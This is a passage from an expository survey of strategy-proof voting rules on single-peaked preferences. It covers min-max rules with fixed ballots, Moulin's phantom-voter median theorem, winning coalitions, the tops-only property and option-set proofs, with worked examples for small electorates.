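2. Then move the voters in B to m, one at a time. The outcome can't move left. We arrive at the extreme profile of A, so x ≤ β_A.
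3. Go back to the end of the first stage and move the voters in B to 1 instead. The outcome can't move right. We arrive at the extreme profile of A∪B, the set of all voters in A or B, so β_(A∪B) ≤ x.

Together, these give

β_(A∪B) ≤ x ≤ β_A.

It remains to show that the lowest ceiling in the min-max formula is x. No ceiling is lower than x:

- If S contains a voter from C, her peak is larger than x, so the ceiling is too.
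- If S contains a voter from B, her peak is x, so the ceiling is at least x.
- If S contains only voters from A, or nobody at all, then β_S ≥ β_A ≥ x by the ordering condition, so the ceiling is at least x.

The set A∪B has a ceiling of exactly x. Its fixed ballot is at most x, and so are all of its members' peaks. If B has any members, one of those peaks equals x. If B is empty, then A∪B is the same set as A, and the two inequalities give β_A = x. The smallest ceiling is therefore x, which is what the formula had to produce. ∎

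This direct proof follows Achuthankutty and Roy (2017), in *On Single-peaked Domains and Min-max Rules*. Moulin and Weymark instead use induction on the number of voters, and Weymark supplies many steps that Moulin's proof omits. Border and Jordan had already found a proof without induction. They worked with the mirror-image formula, which takes the largest of several minimums. In the notation used here, it is

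f = max over all S ⊆ N of min{β_(N∖S), p_i for i in S},

where N∖S is the set of voters outside S. Each set now imposes a floor under the outcome, and the outcome is the highest floor. Border and Jordan first prove that the two sides agree at most profiles, and then use the continuity of both sides to cover the rest.

Their set of alternatives, like Moulin's, is the whole real line, which has no endpoints and so no extreme profiles. Weymark therefore lets the peaks in S move left without bound and all other peaks move right without bound, and defines β_S as the limit of the outcomes, which may be minus or plus infinity. Weymark's version of the theorem covers every set of at least two points on the line, including the finite sets used here.

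We can also recover the fixed ballots of any min-max rule from its outcomes at the extreme profiles. At the extreme profile of S, L(x) = S for every x below m, so the rule chooses the first x with β_S ≤ x, which is β_S itself. Different lists of fixed ballots therefore give different rules, and we can count the strategy-proof, tops-only rules by counting the lists that satisfy the ordering condition. For three voters and three alternatives there are 168 such rules, 129 of them unanimous.

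The proof has to assume that f is tops-only. Majority vote between the two ends of the line is strategy-proof but not tops-only. With an odd number of voters, it agrees with the median at every extreme profile but differs from it at some others, so it cannot be a min-max rule. Later work showed that every unanimous strategy-proof rule is tops-only, so the theorem for unanimous rules does not need that assumption.

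### A rule for three voters and five alternatives

Let n = 3 and m = 5, and take these fixed ballots: β_∅ = 5, β_1 = 3, β_2 = β_3 = 5, β_12 = 2, β_13 = 3, β_23 = 4 and β_N = 1. They satisfy the ordering condition. For example, β_12 = 2 is no larger than β_1 = 3 or β_2 = 5. The voters are unequal, since voter 1 alone can keep the outcome at or below 3, while neither voter 2 nor voter 3 alone can keep it below 5.

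The table shows the outcome at each of the eight extreme profiles. Its last column shows the ceiling that each set imposes if the peaks are 2, 4 and 5.

| Set S | Peaks in the extreme profile of S | Outcome there (β_S) | Ceiling if the peaks are 2, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| {1} | 1, 5, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| {2} | 5, 1, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| {3} | 5, 5, 1 | 5 | 5 |
| {1, 2} | 1, 1, 5 | 2 | 4 |
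| {1, 3} | 1, 5, 1 | 3 | 5 |
| {2, 3} | 5, 1, 1 | 4 | 5 |
| N | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 5 |

In the profile with peaks 1, 1 and 5, voter 1 alone imposes a ceiling of 3, and voters 1 and 2 together impose a ceiling of 2. Every other set has a ceiling of 5, so the outcome is 2, which is β_12. The other seven rows work the same way. Unanimity fixes the first and last of the eight numbers, and the remaining six determine the outcome for all 125 lists of peaks. There are 1,884 ways to choose those six numbers, and each gives a different unanimous rule.

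With peaks 2, 4 and 5, the lowest ceiling is 3, so the rule elects 3, although nobody ranks it first. The lemma gives the same answer. L(1) is empty, and β_∅ = 5 exceeds 1. L(2) = {1}, and β_1 = 3 exceeds 2. L(3) is also {1}, but β_1 ≤ 3. In the notation of the necessity proof, A = {1} and B is empty, so both bounds on the outcome are β_1 = 3.

If voter 1's peak were 4 instead of 2, the outcome would be 4. A would be empty and B would be {1, 2}, so the bounds would be β_12 = 2 and β_∅ = 5. The outcome lies strictly between these fixed ballots, so the peaks determine it. In general, if a min-max rule elects an alternative that is nobody's peak, that alternative must be a fixed ballot.

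We can test every possible lie at the profile with peaks 2, 4 and 5 by changing one report at a time.

| Voter who changes her report | Reports 1 | Reports 2 | Reports 3 | Reports 4 | Reports 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 (true peak 2) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Voter 2 (true peak 4) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Voter 3 (true peak 5) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Voter 1 would like an outcome of 2 but can only raise the outcome, and voter 2 would like 4 but can only lower it. Voter 3 has no influence at this profile. Nobody gains by lying, whatever single-peaked rankings they hold.

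In each row, the outcomes that a voter can reach while the other reports stay fixed form an interval, called her *option set*. It runs from 3 to 5 for voter 1 and from 2 to 3 for voter 2, and contains only 3 for voter 3. The rule elects the point of the interval closest to the voter's report, so a truthful report gives her the point closest to her true peak. Border and Jordan picture a voter who carries the outcome along with her and then hands it to another voter or leaves it at a fixed ballot. The outcome never moves further than the report does. For example, as voter 2's report moves from 1 to 5, the outcome stays at 2 until her report reaches 2, moves with it to 3 and stays there.

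### Catching a rule that isn't on the list

The necessity proof also gives a way to find a profitable lie under a particular tops-only rule. Suppose our three voters elect the average of their peaks, rounded to the nearest whole number. At the extreme profile with peaks 1, 1 and 5, the average is 7/3, so the rule elects 2. If the rule were strategy-proof, it would have to be the min-max rule whose fixed ballots are its outcomes at the extreme profiles, so β_12 would be 2.

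Now let the peaks be 1, 1 and 2. The average is 4/3, so the outcome is 1. Voters 1 and 2 have their peaks at the outcome and voter 3's peak is to its right, so A is empty and B = {1, 2}. The proof requires β_12 ≤ 1, but β_12 is 2. To find who can gain, we follow the proof's path from this profile to the extreme profile of B. Only voter 3's report changes, from 2 to 5, and the outcome rises from 1 to 2. Voter 3's true peak is 2, so she gets her favourite by reporting 5.

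The same search works for any tops-only rule that is not a min-max rule. We compute the outcomes at the extreme profiles and use them as fixed ballots. If they violate the ordering condition, some voter has a profitable lie at one of two extreme profiles that differ only in that voter's peak. Otherwise we look for a profile at which the formula and the rule disagree. The outcome there must be larger than β_A or smaller than β_(A∪B), and we can reach the corresponding extreme profile by changing at most n reports, one at a time. One of these changes moves the outcome in a way that a strategy-proof rule does not allow, and step 1 gives a ranking for which a lie is profitable.

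## 1980 to 1993: equal treatment, efficiency and the median with phantom voters

Under Moulin's theorem, the designer of a strategy-proof rule must choose 2^n fixed ballots, which is more than a billion numbers for 30 voters. Most committees also want a rule to treat members alike and never to choose one option when everyone prefers another. Each requirement amounts to a simple condition on the fixed ballots, and together they reduce the billion numbers to 29. The proofs of necessity are short because every fixed ballot is the outcome at an extreme profile, and we only have to apply the axiom there.

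### Efficiency fixes two ballots

**Theorem.** A min-max rule is efficient if and only if β_∅ = m and β_N = 1.

*Necessity.* Efficiency implies unanimity, and a unanimous rule must have these two values, as the extreme profiles of ∅ and N show.

*Sufficiency.* If β_N = 1, the ceiling that N imposes is the highest peak, so the outcome never lies to the right of all peaks. The ceiling of any other non-empty set is at least as high as the peaks of its members, and the ceiling of the empty set is m. No ceiling is therefore lower than the lowest peak. The outcome lies between the lowest and highest peaks, which on a line makes it efficient. ∎

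The much weaker condition that the rule elects each alternative at some profile requires the same two values, because the outcomes of a min-max rule range from β_N to β_∅. Both Weymark and Jennings et al. conclude that a min-max rule that can elect every alternative is efficient at every profile.

### Equal treatment leaves n + 1 numbers

**Theorem.** A min-max rule is anonymous if and only if β_S = β_T for all sets S and T of the same size.

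*Necessity.* If S and T have the same size, their extreme profiles have the same number of voters with peak 1 and the same number with peak m. We can therefore turn one profile into the other by swapping rankings among the voters. An anonymous rule elects the same alternative at both, so β_S = β_T.

*Sufficiency.* By the lemma on cutoffs, the outcome is at most x if and only if β_L(x) ≤ x. If fixed ballots depend only on size, this condition depends only on how many voters have peaks at x or to its left, and swapping rankings doesn't change that number. ∎

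The earlier rule for three voters and five alternatives fails the test, because β_1 = 3 and β_2 = 5.

In an anonymous rule, all sets with k members have the same fixed ballot, which we can write as b_k. The ordering condition becomes b_0 ≥ b_1 ≥ ... ≥ b_n. With three voters and five alternatives, there are 70 such lists, and 15 of them also have b_0 = 5 and b_3 = 1. So 15 of the 1,884 unanimous min-max rules are anonymous.

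Jennings and colleagues prove that voter i's report never affects the outcome if and only if adding i to a set never changes the set's fixed ballot. The condition is necessary because the extreme profiles of S and of S with i added differ only in voter i's report, so a rule that ignores i must elect the same alternative at both.

### From the min-max formula to a median

**Theorem (Moulin, 1980).** A tops-only voting rule is strategy-proof and anonymous if and only if there are fixed ballots b_0, ..., b_n such that the outcome is always the median of the voters' peaks p_1, ..., p_n and these ballots. Such a rule is also efficient if and only if the outcome is always the median of the n peaks and only n − 1 fixed ballots, b_1, ..., b_(n−1).

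Moulin proved this separately from the min-max theorem. Weymark instead derives it from the min-max theorem by means of an identity about medians. If b_0 ≥ b_1 ≥ ... ≥ b_n, then

med{p_1, ..., p_n, b_0, ..., b_n} = min over all S ⊆ N of max{b_|S|, p_i for i in S},

where |S| is the number of voters in S. The right-hand side is the min-max formula for an anonymous rule.

*Proof.*

1. There are 2n + 1 numbers on the left, so the median is number n + 1 in order of size. Choose any n + 1 of the numbers and take their maximum. If we choose the n + 1 smallest, the maximum is the median. No other choice gives a lower maximum, because only n numbers come before the median. So the median is the lowest maximum that n + 1 of the numbers can have.
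2. Every choice of n + 1 numbers consists of the peaks of some set S of voters and n + 1 − |S| fixed ballots.
3. For a given S, we get the lowest maximum by taking the smallest fixed ballots. These are b_n, b_(n−1) and so on down to b_|S|, which is the largest of them. The maximum is then the larger of b_|S| and the highest peak in S. Taking the lowest of these values over all sets S gives the right-hand side. ∎

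Both directions of the first half of Moulin's theorem follow. An anonymous strategy-proof rule is a min-max rule whose fixed ballots depend only on the size of the coalition, so it is a median with phantom voters. Conversely, any such median is a min-max rule and therefore strategy-proof.

If the rule is efficient, b_0 = m and b_n = 1. Removing these two ballots, one at each end, does not move the median and leaves n − 1 fixed ballots. Conversely, having n − 1 fixed ballots guarantees efficiency. The median of 2n − 1 numbers is in place n, counting from either end. The n − 1 fixed ballots cannot fill n places, so at least one peak lies at the outcome or to its left, and at least one lies at the outcome or to its right.

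Three voters have peaks on the line from 1 to 5, and the fixed ballots are at 2 and 5. With the endpoints included, the full list is b_0 = 5, b_1 = 5, b_2 = 2 and b_3 = 1. If the peaks are 1, 1 and 4, the outcome is the median of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5, which is 2. If they are 1, 3 and 4, it is the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which is 3. The min-max formula gives the same outcomes.

| Size of S | Fixed ballot | Lowest ceiling if the peaks are 1, 1, 4 | Lowest ceiling if the peaks are 1, 3, 4 |
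|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Outcome | | 2 | 3 |

This rule elects the median peak unless that peak is 1. In that case it elects 1 if all three voters have their peak there, and 2 otherwise. Two voters can keep the outcome at or below 2, 3 or 4, but electing 1, the leftmost alternative, requires all three.

### Where familiar rules put their fixed ballots

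| Rule | The n + 1 fixed ballots | The n − 1 fixed ballots |
|---|---|---|
| k-th lowest peak | k at m, the other n + 1 − k at 1 | k − 1 at m, the other n − k at 1 |
| Black's median (n odd) | (n + 1)/2 at each end | (n − 1)/2 at each end |
| Always elect x | all at x | none, unless the line has only one alternative |

The constant rule needs n + 1 phantom ballots at x so that they outnumber the n voters' peaks and the median is always x. With n − 1 phantom ballots, the voters are in the majority.

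The formula also covers even electorates, for which Black let the chair break ties. If n is even, we can put (n − 2)/2 fixed ballots at each end and the last one at some alternative c. The outcome is then the median of c and the two middle peaks, which is c if it lies between those peaks and otherwise the middle peak nearer to c. An agreed default c replaces the chair's tie-breaking vote, so no member has more power than another.

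Jennings and colleagues also identify the axiom that singles out the k-th lowest peak rules. They call a rule *strictly responsive* if the outcome moves right whenever every voter's peak moves right.

**Theorem.** A min-max rule is strictly responsive if and only if all its fixed ballots are at 1 or m, and both values occur.

*Necessity.* Suppose β_S = x lies strictly between 1 and m. The outcome is x at the extreme profile of S, where the voters in S are at 1 and the rest are at m. Because the rule is uncompromising, the outcome remains x if only the voters outside S move to x, and also if only the voters in S move to x instead. Every voter's peak is further right in the second of these new profiles than in the first, but the outcome is the same, so the rule is not strictly responsive. If all fixed ballots are at the same end, the rule is constant, so it is not strictly responsive either.

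*Sufficiency.* By the ordering condition, β_∅ = m and β_N = 1. The outcome is the lowest of the highest peaks in those sets whose fixed ballot is 1. If every peak moves right, so does the highest peak in each of these sets, and the lowest of them. ∎

If the rule is also anonymous, its list b_0, ..., b_n consists of some number k of m's followed by 1's, so the rule selects the k-th lowest peak. Strategy-proofness, anonymity and strict responsiveness therefore characterise the k-th lowest peak rules among tops-only rules.

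### Border and Jordan's phantom voters

The name *phantom voter* comes from Border and Jordan (1983). Under their definition, which uses no formula, a point is a phantom voter's peak if the rule elects it at some profile in which it is nobody's peak. They study rules on the whole real line, where an uncompromising rule for n voters has at most 2^n phantom voters, or at most 2^n − 2 if it is also unanimous.

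They justify the name "phantom voters" by turning the phantoms into real voters. Every uncompromising rule for n voters with P phantoms can be extended to an uncompromising rule for n + P voters that always elects some voter's peak. If the P additional voters report the phantoms' positions, the larger rule gives the same outcome as the original. In the anonymous and efficient case, the larger rule can be the median of 2n − 1 peaks. Because 2n − 1 is odd, Black's theorem applies, and the outcome beats every other alternative in a majority vote among the n voters and n − 1 phantoms.

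Border and Jordan also show that a differentiable uncompromising rule must be constant or dictatorial. The outcome changes with a voter's report only within her option set, so its graph has corners unless that set is a single point or the whole line.

Their main extension is to decisions with several dimensions, such as a committee's choice of both a tax rate and a level of defence spending. Suppose preferences are *separable*, meaning that a voter's ranking of tax rates does not depend on the level of spending, and vice versa. A unanimous rule is then strategy-proof if and only if it applies a unanimous strategy-proof rule to each dimension separately.

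In two dimensions, a strategy-proof rule can be unanimous without being efficient, so the equivalence between unanimity and efficiency is special to one dimension. Suppose two voters choose a point in a plane, and each wants it as close as possible to her favourite. Voter 1 decides the horizontal coordinate and voter 2 the vertical one. This rule is unanimous and strategy-proof. If their favourites are (0, 0) and (2, 2), the outcome is (0, 2), at distance 2 from both. Both would prefer (1, 1), which is only about 1.4 away.

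Separability is essential. For example, if voter 1's favourite tax rate depends slightly on spending, which voter 2 decides, voter 2 can misreport her favourite level of spending to influence the tax rate. Border and Jordan prove that if voters may have quadratic preferences with even a small dependence of this kind, every unanimous strategy-proof rule is dictatorial. They left open what happens when some combinations of levels are unavailable. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998) gave a partial answer. Separate rules for each dimension may together produce an unavailable combination, so the rules must satisfy an additional "intersection property".

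### Winning coalitions

A rule can also be described without fixed ballots, by specifying which voters can hold the outcome down. *Generalized median voter schemes and committees* (Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti, 1993) uses this description for the strategy-proof rules that can elect every alternative, in one dimension and in several.

For every alternative k, we make a list W_k of *winning coalitions*, which are sets of voters. The lists must satisfy three conditions:

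- A winning coalition at k still wins at k if more voters join it.
- A coalition that wins at k also wins at every alternative to the right of k.
- Every coalition, including the empty one, wins at m.

The rule elects the leftmost k for which the voters with peaks at k or to its left form a winning coalition at k.

**Theorem.** The rules defined by winning coalitions are exactly the min-max rules.

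*Proof.* Given a min-max rule, let W_k consist of the sets S with β_S ≤ k. The ordering condition gives the first requirement on the lists, and the other two are immediate. By the lemma on cutoffs, the outcome of the min-max rule is at most k if and only if L(k) is in W_k. So the rule elects the leftmost k for which L(k) is in W_k.

Conversely, start with any lists that satisfy the three conditions. Let β_S be the leftmost alternative at which S wins, which exists because every coalition wins at m. More members can only move this alternative to the left, so the ordering condition holds. A coalition that wins somewhere also wins at everything further right, so S is in W_k if and only if β_S ≤ k. These are the lists that we would have obtained from the fixed ballots β_S, and the first half of the proof shows that both descriptions give the same outcomes. ∎

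Consider again the unequal rule with β_∅ = 5, β_1 = 3, β_2 = β_3 = 5, β_12 = 2, β_13 = 3, β_23 = 4 and β_N = 1. Let voter 1's peak be 5, voter 2's peak 2 and voter 3's peak 3.

| k | Smallest winning coalitions at k | Voters with peaks at most k | Do they win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 3} | nobody | no |
| 2 | {1, 2} | {2} | no |
| 3 | {1} | {2, 3} | no |
| 4 | {1} and {2, 3} | {2, 3} | yes |
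| 5 | the empty coalition | {1, 2, 3} | yes |

The outcome is 4. The min-max formula gives the same outcome, because the set {2, 3} has a ceiling of 4 and every other set has a ceiling of 5. No real voter has a peak at 4, so in Border and Jordan's terms a phantom voter has won.

When a rule is anonymous, each list reduces to a quota, the number of voters that a coalition needs. The rule with phantom voters at 2 and 5 has a quota of three at alternative 1, two at alternatives 2, 3 and 4, and zero at 5. Lederer's thresholds θ_i are such quotas, expressed as shares of the electorate.

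Winning coalitions require only that the possible outcomes have an order, so they are also useful outside the original setting. Alcalde-Unzu, Gallo and Vorsatz (2024), in *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences*, study where to put a facility such as a dog park. Some residents want it near a favourite spot. Others have a least favourite spot and like the park better the further it is from there. If the planner knows which residents are of which type, every strategy-proof rule has two stages. Winning coalitions of the residents with peaks first select either one location or a pair of neighbouring possible outcomes. Each pair that the rule allows counts as a point on the line between its two members. If a pair is selected, a vote that also includes the other residents decides between the two locations. When the possible outcomes form an interval of the real line,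 there are no neighbouring pairs, so the other residents have no influence.

### One function for every form

Jennings and colleagues connect the median, the min-max formula and the winning coalitions through a *phantom function*. This function assigns an outcome to every extreme profile, and the outcome never moves left when a voter's ballot changes from 1 to m. The function is the list of fixed ballots β_S, so each phantom function corresponds to exactly one strategy-proof rule for voters who report peaks. The min-max formula, the winning coalitions and the cutoff test are different ways of computing an outcome from this function.

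It also yields a median formula for rules that treat voters unequally. Put the voters in order of their peaks, breaking ties in any way, and let S_k contain the k voters with the lowest peaks. Then

f = med{p_1, ..., p_n, β_(S_0), β_(S_1), ..., β_(S_n)}.

The median still includes n + 1 fixed ballots, but the order of the voters' peaks determines which of the 2^n ballots they are.

*Proof.* The median of 2n + 1 numbers is at most x if and only if at least n + 1 of them are at most x. Suppose c peaks are at most x, so that S_c is the set L(x). At least n + 1 − c fixed ballots must then be at most x as well. By the ordering condition, the n + 1 − c smallest ballots are those of S_n, S_(n−1) and so on down to S_c, and the largest of these is the ballot of S_c. The median is therefore at most x if and only if β_L(x) ≤ x, which is the cutoff test for the min-max rule. ∎

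For the unequal rule with peaks 5, 2 and 3, the voters in increasing order of their peaks are 2, 3 and 1. The sets are ∅, {2}, {2, 3} and N, and their fixed ballots are 5, 5, 4 and 1. The median of the seven numbers 5, 2, 3, 5, 5, 4 and 1 is 4, as before.

For anonymous rules, Jennings and colleagues write the phantom function as a *grading curve* g, which maps the share of voters at m in an extreme profile to the outcome. In the notation above, b_k = g((n − k)/n). A single curve defines a rule for every number of voters, so each electorate size doesn't need its own list of phantom voters. For example, a straight line spaces the phantom voters evenly however many voters there are.

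A committee that changes in size may want its rule to be *consistent*, meaning that if two separate groups of voters would each elect x, the two groups together also elect x. Jennings and colleagues prove that an anonymous strategy-proof rule is consistent if and only if it uses the same grading curve for every size of electorate. The rule that elects the second-lowest peak is not consistent. Suppose two groups each have two voters, with peaks 1 and 3. Each group elects 3, but together the four voters have peaks 1, 1, 3 and 3, so they elect 1.

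## 1990 to 2011: proving that only peaks can matter

Moulin assumed that the outcome depends only on the voters' peaks. A committee might also want to use other information in the rankings, such as whether a member who likes 20 degrees best would rather be too cold or too warm. Barberà and Peleg (1990), Barberà and Jackson (1994), Sprumont (1995), Ching (1997) and Weymark (2011) helped replace Moulin's assumption with a proof. On the domain of all single-peaked rankings, a strategy-proof rule can use more than the peaks only if it never chooses some alternative that lies between two it can choose.

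### A majority vote without the middle

Three voters choose among alternatives 1, 2 and 3 by a majority vote between 1 and 3. Voters with peak 1 or 3 vote for their peak. A voter with peak 2 may rank either 1 or 3 second, and she votes for the one she ranks second.

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 3 |

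The peaks are 1, 2 and 3 in both rows, so the rule is not tops-only. It is strategy-proof, because a voter who lies can only move her support to whichever of 1 and 3 she likes less.

The *range* of a rule is the set of alternatives it elects at some profile. A range has a *gap* if it leaves out an alternative between two of its members. Here the range is {1, 3}, with a gap at 2.

**Theorem (Weymark, 2011).** Let the domain contain all single-peaked rankings. A strategy-proof rule is tops-only if and only if its range has no gap.

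One half of the proof turns the table into a general construction. It uses the fact that a strategy-proof rule elects x whenever x is every voter's favorite among the alternatives in the rule's range. To see why, we can start from a profile at which the rule elects x and switch the voters one at a time to the rankings in which x is their favorite in the range. If the outcome moved away from x, the voter who had just switched would prefer x and could get it back by reporting her old ranking.

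*A rule with a gap is not tops-only.* Suppose x and z are in the range, and no alternative between them is. Choose an alternative y between them, and consider two rankings with peak y. The first puts everything to the left of y above everything to its right, so x is its favourite in the range. The second does the reverse, and its favourite in the range is z. If all voters hold the first ranking, the rule elects x, and if all hold the second, it elects z. The peaks are the same in both profiles. ∎

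### Groups that lie together

The other half of the proof is much easier if we know that groups cannot gain by lying. A rule is *group strategy-proof* if no group of voters can misreport together and get an outcome that all its members prefer. Because rankings have no ties, any change of outcome makes each member better or worse off, so it makes no difference whether we require every member to gain or only that none loses.

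Group strategy-proofness is, in general, stronger than strategy-proofness. In the earlier example where two voters each decide one coordinate of a point, neither can gain by misreporting alone, but if both report (1, 1), they get a point that both prefer to the truthful outcome.

The cutoff lemma showed that min-max rules on a line are group strategy-proof, but we can't use that result here because we don't yet know that the rule is a min-max rule. *Individual versus group strategy-proofness* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2010) gives conditions on a domain under which individual and group strategy-proofness are equivalent for every rule defined on it, and Weymark notes that the single-peaked domain meets conditions of this kind. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues prove the same equivalence in the dog park problem for residents with single-peaked or single-dipped preferences.

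For the domain of all single-peaked rankings, one well-chosen ranking is enough for a direct proof.

**Every strategy-proof rule on this domain is group strategy-proof.** Suppose the truthful outcome is x, and the members of a group G all prefer y to x and can get y by misreporting together. Assume y < x; the other case is the mirror image. Let Q be the ranking y, y + 1, ..., m, y − 1, ..., 1.

1. *Start from the truthful profile and give Q to the members of G, one at a time.* Suppose the outcome moves from x to some w when a member changes to Q. A voter who truly holds Q must like w better than x, since she could otherwise get x back. The only alternatives that Q ranks above x are y, ..., x − 1, so w is one of them. But the member truly prefers y to x, and a single-peaked ranking never puts the middle one of three alternatives last, so she also prefers w to x. She would therefore gain by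 reporting Q. The outcome must remain x.
2. *Start from the false profile, where the outcome is y, and give Q to the members of G, one at a time.* The favourite of a voter with ranking Q is y, so if the outcome moved away from y, she would go back to her previous report. The outcome must remain y.

Both sequences end at the same profile, in which all members of G hold Q and the other voters are truthful. The rule can't elect both x and y there. ∎

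### Handing one voter's ranking to others

The rest of the proof follows an argument that Achuthankutty and Roy use for unanimous rules. The argument also works for any strategy-proof rule whose range has no gap.

*A rule without a gap is tops-only.* Suppose it isn't. Then some voter i can change the outcome from z to y by replacing her ranking P_i with another ranking P_i′ that has the same peak x. By strategy-proofness, z is above y in P_i and below y in P_i′. Two single-peaked rankings with the same peak can order a pair of alternatives differently only if the pair lies on opposite sides of the peak, so x is between y and z. Let y be to the left of x and z to the right.

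Let w be the outcome after every voter whose peak is at x or to its right switches to P_i and the other voters keep their preferences.

1. *w is not to the right of x.* No peak is now to the right of x, so if w were, all voters would prefer x to w. Since y and z are in the range and the range has no gap, x is in it too. The voters could therefore get x by jointly reporting a profile at which the rule elects it.
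2. *w is not to the right of y either.* Go back to the profile with P_i′, where the outcome is y. Voter i and all the others who are about to receive P_i have peaks at x or to its right, so they prefer everything from y + 1 to x to y. If w were one of these alternatives, they would gain by jointly reporting P_i.
3. *w is not y or anything to its left.* In the new profile, all members of this group hold P_i, which puts z above y and y above everything further left. If w were y or lower, they could return to the rankings they held when the outcome was z, and they would all gain.

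This leaves no possible value for w. ∎

The first step of this argument fails for the majority vote between 1 and 3. Let i be voter 2 from the table, and let P_i be 2, 3, 1. If voter 3 also has this ranking, the outcome is 3. All three voters then prefer 2 to 3, but no combination of reports can produce 2.

A unanimous rule elects every alternative at some profile, so its range has no gap. Moulin's theorem therefore holds for unanimous rules without the tops-only assumption. On the domain of all single-peaked rankings, the unanimous strategy-proof rules are exactly the min-max rules with β_∅ = m and β_N = 1. Every efficient rule is unanimous, so Moulin's theorem on anonymous and efficient rules does not need the tops-only assumption either.

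The proof assigns one voter's ranking to other voters, so their domains must include it. This may be impossible if voters have different domains, and some unanimous, strategy-proof rules then depend on more than the peaks. In *Tops-Only Domains* (2009), Chatterji and Sen look for general conditions on a shared domain under which every unanimous, strategy-proof rule is tops-only. Achuthankutty and Roy needed a separate proof because a single-peaked domain need not satisfy Chatterji and Sen's condition.

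### All the strategy-proof rules on a finite line

The theorem also describes the rules with gaps. Let B be the range of a strategy-proof rule. If a voter changes her ranking without reordering the alternatives in B, the outcome can't change, because she can move it from x to y only by reversing her ranking of x and y. The rule therefore depends only on how voters rank the alternatives in B.

We can treat B as a shorter line of its own. The voters' rankings of B are single-peaked on it, and every single-peaked ranking of B is part of some single-peaked ranking of the whole line. On this shorter line the range leaves nothing out, so the rule is a unanimous min-max rule. This gives a complete list, with no assumption except strategy-proofness:

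**A rule on the domain of all single-peaked rankings is strategy-proof if and only if, for some set B of alternatives, it applies a unanimous min-max rule on B to each voter's favourite in B.**

The converse holds because each voter's ranking of B is single-peaked, and she never gets anything outside B.

In the majority vote, B is {1, 3}, and a voter with ranking 2, 1, 3 counts as a voter with peak 1. Weymark (2004), in *Strategy-Proofness and the Tops-Only Property*, defines the tops-only property by each voter's favourite in the range instead of her favourite on the whole line. By that definition, the majority vote and every other strategy-proof rule on a finite line are tops-only.

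With three voters and three alternatives, 168 strategy-proof rules are tops-only. The rest have range {1, 3}, the only range with a gap. Each of these is determined by the sets of voters who can elect 1 if they all prefer it to 3. Adding voters to such a set gives another such set, which leaves 20 possible lists of sets. Two of these lists make the rule constant, and the other 18 bring the total to 186 strategy-proof rules, out of about 3.4 × 10^30 rules.

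On a continuous line the list is harder to write down, because a voter may be indifferent between two alternatives on opposite sides of her peak. If these are the two ends of a gap in the rule's range, she has two favourites in the range, and the rule must choose which one to count. In *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Functions*, Barberà and Jackson found all the strategy-proof rules in this setting. According to Weymark, they were also the first to connect the tops-only property with the shape of the range. They state what property a tie-breaking method must have to keep the rule strategy-proof, but not how to construct one.

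Other assumptions also exclude gaps on a continuous line. Sprumont assumed directly that the range is an interval. Ching assumed that the rule is continuous, meaning that small changes in preferences lead to small changes in the outcome. A gap would violate continuity, because the outcome would have to jump across it at some point as the voters' preferences changed gradually from a profile with an outcome on one side to a profile with an outcome on the other.

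Berga and Moreno (2007), in *Strategic Requirements with Indifference*, instead require a rule to be *non-bossy*, meaning that no voter can change the outcome without making it better or worse for herself. A majority vote between the two ends of the interval from 0 to 1 violates this condition, because a voter with peak 1/2 who likes 0 and 1 equally decides the outcome when the others are evenly split. Berga and Moreno prove that a strategy-proof rule for single-peaked preferences is non-bossy if and only if its range has no gap, so the min-max rules are the only strategy-proof, non-bossy ones.

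### Option sets

The techniques behind many of these results go back to Barberà and Peleg, who proved a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for voters with continuous preferences. Weymark observes that the tops-only property follows from their main theorem, although they don't prove it separately. Their paper also revived a method that several economists had introduced in the early 1980s.

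The method fixes some voters' reports and studies the others' option set, which is the set of outcomes they can still reach. It does this for groups as well as for single voters. Under a strategy-proof rule, a voter who tells the truth gets her favourite outcome from her option set.

Weymark uses option sets to show that a strategy-proof rule without a gap is tops-only. The argument is short for a unanimous rule with two voters. Suppose voter 1 may report R or R′, which have the same peak x. Each report leaves voter 2 an option set. Both sets contain x, because voter 2 can also report a peak at x and the rule is unanimous.

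Suppose some y is in the option set after R but not after R′, and let y lie to the right of x. Let z be the alternative closest to y, among those from x to y, that is in the option set after R′. Let voter 2 have the ranking y, y − 1, ..., 1, y + 1, ..., m. The outcome is then y after R and z after R′, because the option set after R′ contains nothing from z + 1 to y. Voter 1 prefers z to y, since z is closer to her peak on the same side, so if R is her true ranking, she gains by reporting R′.

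So the two option sets must be the same. Voter 2 chooses the same alternative from both, so voter 1's preferences affect the outcome only through their peak. The same argument works with the voters swapped. With three or more voters, the others still face the same option set after R and R′, but they may prefer different alternatives in it, so the general proof needs more steps. Sprumont complained in a survey that proofs of the tops-only property "remain model specific and are often quite complicated". In 2004, Weymark tried to remedy this with a proof strategy that works for several domains.

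### Building the min-max formula one voter at a time

Weymark also uses option sets to prove Moulin's theorem by induction. The direct proof showed why the formula is correct, and the induction shows where its 2^n fixed ballots come from.

Start with one voter and a strategy-proof, tops-only rule. By the theorem on gaps, its range is an interval from some ℓ to some h. The voter gets her favourite in this interval, which is the point closest to her peak q:

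f = min{h, max{q, ℓ}}.

This is the min-max formula for one voter, with β_∅ = h and β_{1} = ℓ.

Now suppose the theorem holds for n voters, and add another voter with peak q.

1. For any fixed reports of the first n voters, what remains is a strategy-proof, tops-only rule for the last voter alone. Her option set is therefore an interval, and she gets the point in it that is closest to q. At the extreme profile of a set S of the first n voters, let the interval run from ℓ_S to h_S.
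2. If we fix q instead, a strategy-proof, tops-only rule for the first n voters remains. By assumption it is a min-max rule, and its fixed ballot for S is the outcome at the extreme profile of S, which is min{h_S, max{q, ℓ_S}}.
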